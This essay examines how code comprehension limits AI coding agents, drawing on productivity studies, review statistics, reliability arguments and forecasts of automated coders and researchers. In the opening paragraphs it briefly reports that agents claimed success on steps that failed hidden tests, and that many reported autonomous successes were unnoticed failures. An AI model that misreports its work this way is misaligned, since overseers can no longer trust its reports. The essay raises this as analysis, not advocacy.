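Since nobody can test everything, teams rerun a limited set of tests after each change. Tests let a company use an agent's work without trusting the agent's reasoning, but only as far as the tests are good. Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that many reported successes of agents working alone for days are failures that nobody noticed. He says mutation testing usually exposes them. It plants small faults in the program, for example by changing < to ≤, and checks whether any test fails. If the tests still pass, they wouldn't have caught that mistake in the agent's code either.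 Gorman gives no figures, but agents in the studies of long projects also reported success on many steps that failed hidden tests.

A proof can cover all inputs at once. The program that reads zeros and ones, from the tests of output prediction, is a small example. After m repetitions of "01", a is 2(m − 1), b is 2 and the total is m(m + 1). Following the code through one more "01" gives:

| Character | a | b | Added to the total |
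|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2m | 2m |
| 1 | 2m | 2 | 2 |

The new total is m(m + 1) + 2m + 2, which equals (m + 1)(m + 2). That is the same formula with m + 1 in place of m, and a and b also fit the pattern. The formula holds after one repetition, so it holds after any number of them. The proof requires tracing only two characters but covers inputs of every length.

Software can check each step of such a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. People then don't need to trust the model that found the proof, but they still need to check that it proves the right statement. Suppose an agent proves that a sorting function always returns its items in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list also satisfies this statement, which doesn't require the output to contain every input item. Someone has to notice the omission, and for a large system the full statement of what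 the program should do can be very long.

Models still need to follow code to write proofs about it. A model has to understand what the loop does to find the formulas for a, b and the total, and it has to follow the code correctly to show that the formulas stay true as the loop runs. A proof checker rejects faulty proofs, so mistakes in this work are harmless, but a model that makes fewer of them will find more proofs.

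### Which work depends on following code

The table sorts programming work by how much better code following would help. The ratings are judgements based on the earlier evidence, not measurements.

| Work | Dependence on code following | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | high, less if the fault is easy to reproduce | knowing what the program should have done |
| Reviewing a change | high | knowing why someone wants the change |
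| Moving a program to another language | high, less if the old version still runs | deciding which old quirks to keep |
| Maintaining an old system | high | reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Judging a design | moderate | guessing which requests will come later |
| Settling requirements | low | talking to the people who will use the program |
| Choosing what to build | low | knowing what is worth the cost |

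Code review is especially hard because the reviewer usually has no failing input to start from. They have to work out which inputs the change might break, and the existing tests cover only inputs that someone has already thought of. Old systems are hard for a similar reason, since they often have few tests. Their odd behaviour may also be a mistake or something that customers rely on. Tracing the code perfectly could show exactly what it does in such a case, but not whether to preserve that behaviour.

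Understanding a large system also involves more than following its code paths. Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and concluded that understanding a large system is a different activity from understanding code. A programmer deciding where a new feature belongs needs to know what each part is for and how the parts communicate, but can often ignore what each line does.

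### How much time understanding code takes

*Measuring Program Comprehension*, published by Xia, Bao and colleagues in 2017, years before coding agents, has the best figures on how programmers divide their time. The researchers recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. On average, the developers spent 57.6% of their time understanding programs, 24.0% navigating, 5.0% editing code, and the rest on other activities. The share spent on understanding was significantly higher in projects under maintenance than in those still in development, and lower for senior developers than for junior ones.

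If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If understanding takes 57.6% of the time (f = 0.576), making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job by about 2.1 times. If understanding took no time at all, the speedup would be about 2.4 times, because the other 42% of the time would remain. These results depend heavily on what counts as understanding.

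| Part of the work that becomes faster | f | Ten times faster | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| editing code | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| understanding, as a share of an 80-hour fortnight | 29% | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| understanding, as a share of recorded time | 58% | 2.08 | 2.36 |
| understanding and navigating | 82% | 3.76 | 5.43 |

The 29% figure is included because Xia and colleagues counted only time spent on project work at the computer, not meetings or idle periods. They counted about 40 hours per developer over ten working days. If the developers worked eight hours a day, the software didn't record half their working time, though they may have spent some of it thinking about code.

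Even the recorded "understanding" is much broader than following code paths. It includes reading web pages and project documents. The researchers looked closely at 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. In 42% of them, one cause was having to search online and work through the results, and in 40% it was missing or unclear documents. Better tracing would help only indirectly with those. It would help more with the 46% that involved missing or inadequate comments, since a model that can follow the code can explain it. (A session could have several causes.)

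### What the fixed share leaves out

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. If old code became easy to understand, companies would take on jobs they now avoid, such as replacing a system that nobody understands. The gain would then be extra work done rather than time saved on existing work.

The formula also assumes that a developer can delegate understanding the code and keep the rest of the work. Developers read code to decide what to change, and one who approves an agent's change without reading the code is relying on the agent. If checking the agent's explanation takes a third as long as reading the code would have, understanding becomes only three times faster, however quickly the agent works, and the overall gain drops from 2.4 times to about 1.6.

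On the other hand, agents can also do the navigating and editing. If an agent reliably handled a whole change, the time people spend on each change would limit the gain, and one person could supervise several at once. Fewer misunderstandings would also mean fewer bugs to fix later, which could reduce the share of time spent debugging. These effects could push the gain far above 2.4 times, but only if people could safely stop checking most of the work.

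### What developers have produced so far

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that is merged into the main code once it is accepted. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. For the 564 with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

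Some of this increase might have happened without AI. The main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. When the researchers modeled adoption as a single jump, they estimated a 42% increase. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted gave increases of about 14% and 18%. Neither was significant at the usual 5% level, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

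The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased at least as fast as routine changes, so the extra pull requests weren't just the same work split into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. If agents followed old code as well as an expert does, we might expect larger gains in the older repositories, where people usually have the most to work out. The result is therefore weak evidence that poor code following holds agents back. It is weak because the older repositories also use older technology, and they may have fewer tests and more behaviour that developers are afraid to change.

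#### Where the extra work piled up

Pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

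Code review in public projects shows the same strain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular repositories and finds no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI, where the review rate was roughly 80% for pull requests without traces of AI and typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot of code.

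These findings suggest that reliable code following would now help more with reviewing code than with writing it. A model that could work out which inputs a change breaks would reduce the load on human reviewers, who have become the bottleneck. But it would have to make different mistakes from the model that wrote the change, or it would approve code based on the same misreadings.

#### From code to finished software

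*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of software production, using data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

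| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| lines of code | 17.3 times |
| files changed | 3.9 times |
| commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| pull requests | 2.5 times |
| projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| releases | 1.3 times |

Writing 17 times as much code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks such as review, and they estimate how well more AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which means that it makes up for very little. If X is what AI produces at one stage, H is the human effort that has to go with it, and both start at 1 with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

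output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling X while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying X by ten raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any increase in X can achieve. At the next stage, where this output again has to be combined with human effort, the 26% gain shrinks to 10%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but there is a ceiling whatever the weights are. Output can exceed it only if H grows, for instance because people spend the hours they save on writing code on reviewing it.

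The number of releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain any number of new features. But although four large marketplaces had more new apps, the study found no increase in the total use of new apps. Perhaps many of them were poor, or people had no need for more. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where demand may be less of a limit.

### Gorman's wall

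*The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (Gorman, 2026) argues that people misjudge how far agents still have to go. Going from 90% to 99% of steps right means making a tenth as many errors, which Gorman says is as hard as reaching 90% was, and going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. An agent at 90% therefore looks closer to finished than it is. His figure for step reliability includes errors that a check catches before they spread. Even at 99.9%, he points out, a long run is far from certain to succeed. He expects the most economical arrangement to keep a person closely involved.

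His premise that each factor of ten takes the same amount of work is less pessimistic than it sounds, because each one also makes the horizon ten times as long. If each took a year, the tasks agents can handle would become ten times as long every year. That would roughly match the recent trend, since a time horizon that doubles every four months grows tenfold in about 13 months.

There is a real wall only if each tenfold reduction in errors takes more effort than the one before. Gorman also says that effort rises exponentially near 100%, and he cites a graph from ordinary software projects that plots effort against the share of defects removed before release. However, even if each tenfold reduction took the same effort, a graph with a percentage scale would seem to show a wall, because going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point but take as much effort as the first 90.

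The evidence is mixed on how much extra work it takes to make models reliable. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, about three votes per move were enough, according to the voting formula, to cut the error rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Voting needs small steps that each have one correct answer, so it suits tracing code but not designing it. But in OpenAI's own work, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has barely grown. Gorman may therefore be right about work that is hard to check, but is probably wrong about work that can be checked easily and accurately.

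He also says that 99.9% is far better than most development teams have ever achieved. If so, people rely on tests, colleagues and complaints from users to get long projects right, because they aren't reliable at every step either. His argument then supports keeping good checks in the process, but doesn't settle whether a person has to do the checking.

### When forecasters expect an automated coder

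The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

The April forecasts relied on METR's time horizons and therefore had to assume how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo had required 80% success on tasks that take people three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from the four-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success, an agent would need nine doublings, or three years at four months each. Starting from the 16 minutes estimated for OpenAI's real tasks, it would need almost 13,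 or more than four years. (The group's model also lets progress speed up as AI takes over research, which brings its dates forward.)

In August the group largely moved away from this premise. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version of this method in their post assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially until uplift reaches 20. The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's estimates, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

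| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | spring 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The values 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study whose results METR thinks were too low. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is based partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 4 and may well have overestimated it.

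The forecast still depends on reliability, although this method no longer includes it as a number. By the bottleneck formula, people can still do half of the original work at their old speed if the uplift is 2, but no more than 5% if it is 20. The extrapolation therefore assumes that agents will take over nine-tenths of the work people still do, as smoothly as they took over the earlier part. The remaining work probably includes the long, poorly checked tasks at which agents now fail most often. Brendan Halstead raises the related worry that problems with AI systems' judgement and alignment could become the bottleneck.

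A survey at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how far current agents are from an Automated Coder. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, the uplift is about 1.7x. For an Automated Coder, engineers would have to be willing to give up 100% of their team's headcount.

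#### A forecast for 2027

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

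The main reason was METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That implies that AI multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

The premise here is that faster progress with people involved will soon lead to progress without them. A speedup of 1.7 times is weak evidence for that, because AI that only assists people could produce it, and Anthropic's staff attributed most of the gain to such assistance. The argument is stronger when applied to AI improving itself, since a company that makes progress faster will also overcome its agents' weaknesses sooner. But that holds only if more research of the current kind can make agents reliable on long tasks.

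### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. At the rate OpenAI's figures imply, the tasks its agents complete half the time would grow from a little over two hours long in October 2026 to about 23 hours, or three working days, by March 2028. The tasks they complete 80% of the time would reach just under three hours if their length grew as fast, which it hasn't so far.

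A research project that takes three months has about 20 stretches of three days. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each stretch would complete all of them about once in a million attempts if nobody stepped in and it couldn't repair its own mistakes. So reaching the target depends on agents recovering from errors much better than they do now, or on people supervising closely enough to catch the errors, which would keep those people a bottleneck. OpenAI itself expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and names computing power as another limit.

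Some of those tasks have little to do with code paths. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Infobae reports that some of them find the agents lacking in "research taste". One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. If they lose it, better tracing probably won't be the cause, because a model can follow every line of an experiment's code correctly and still be unable to judge whether the experiment was worth running.
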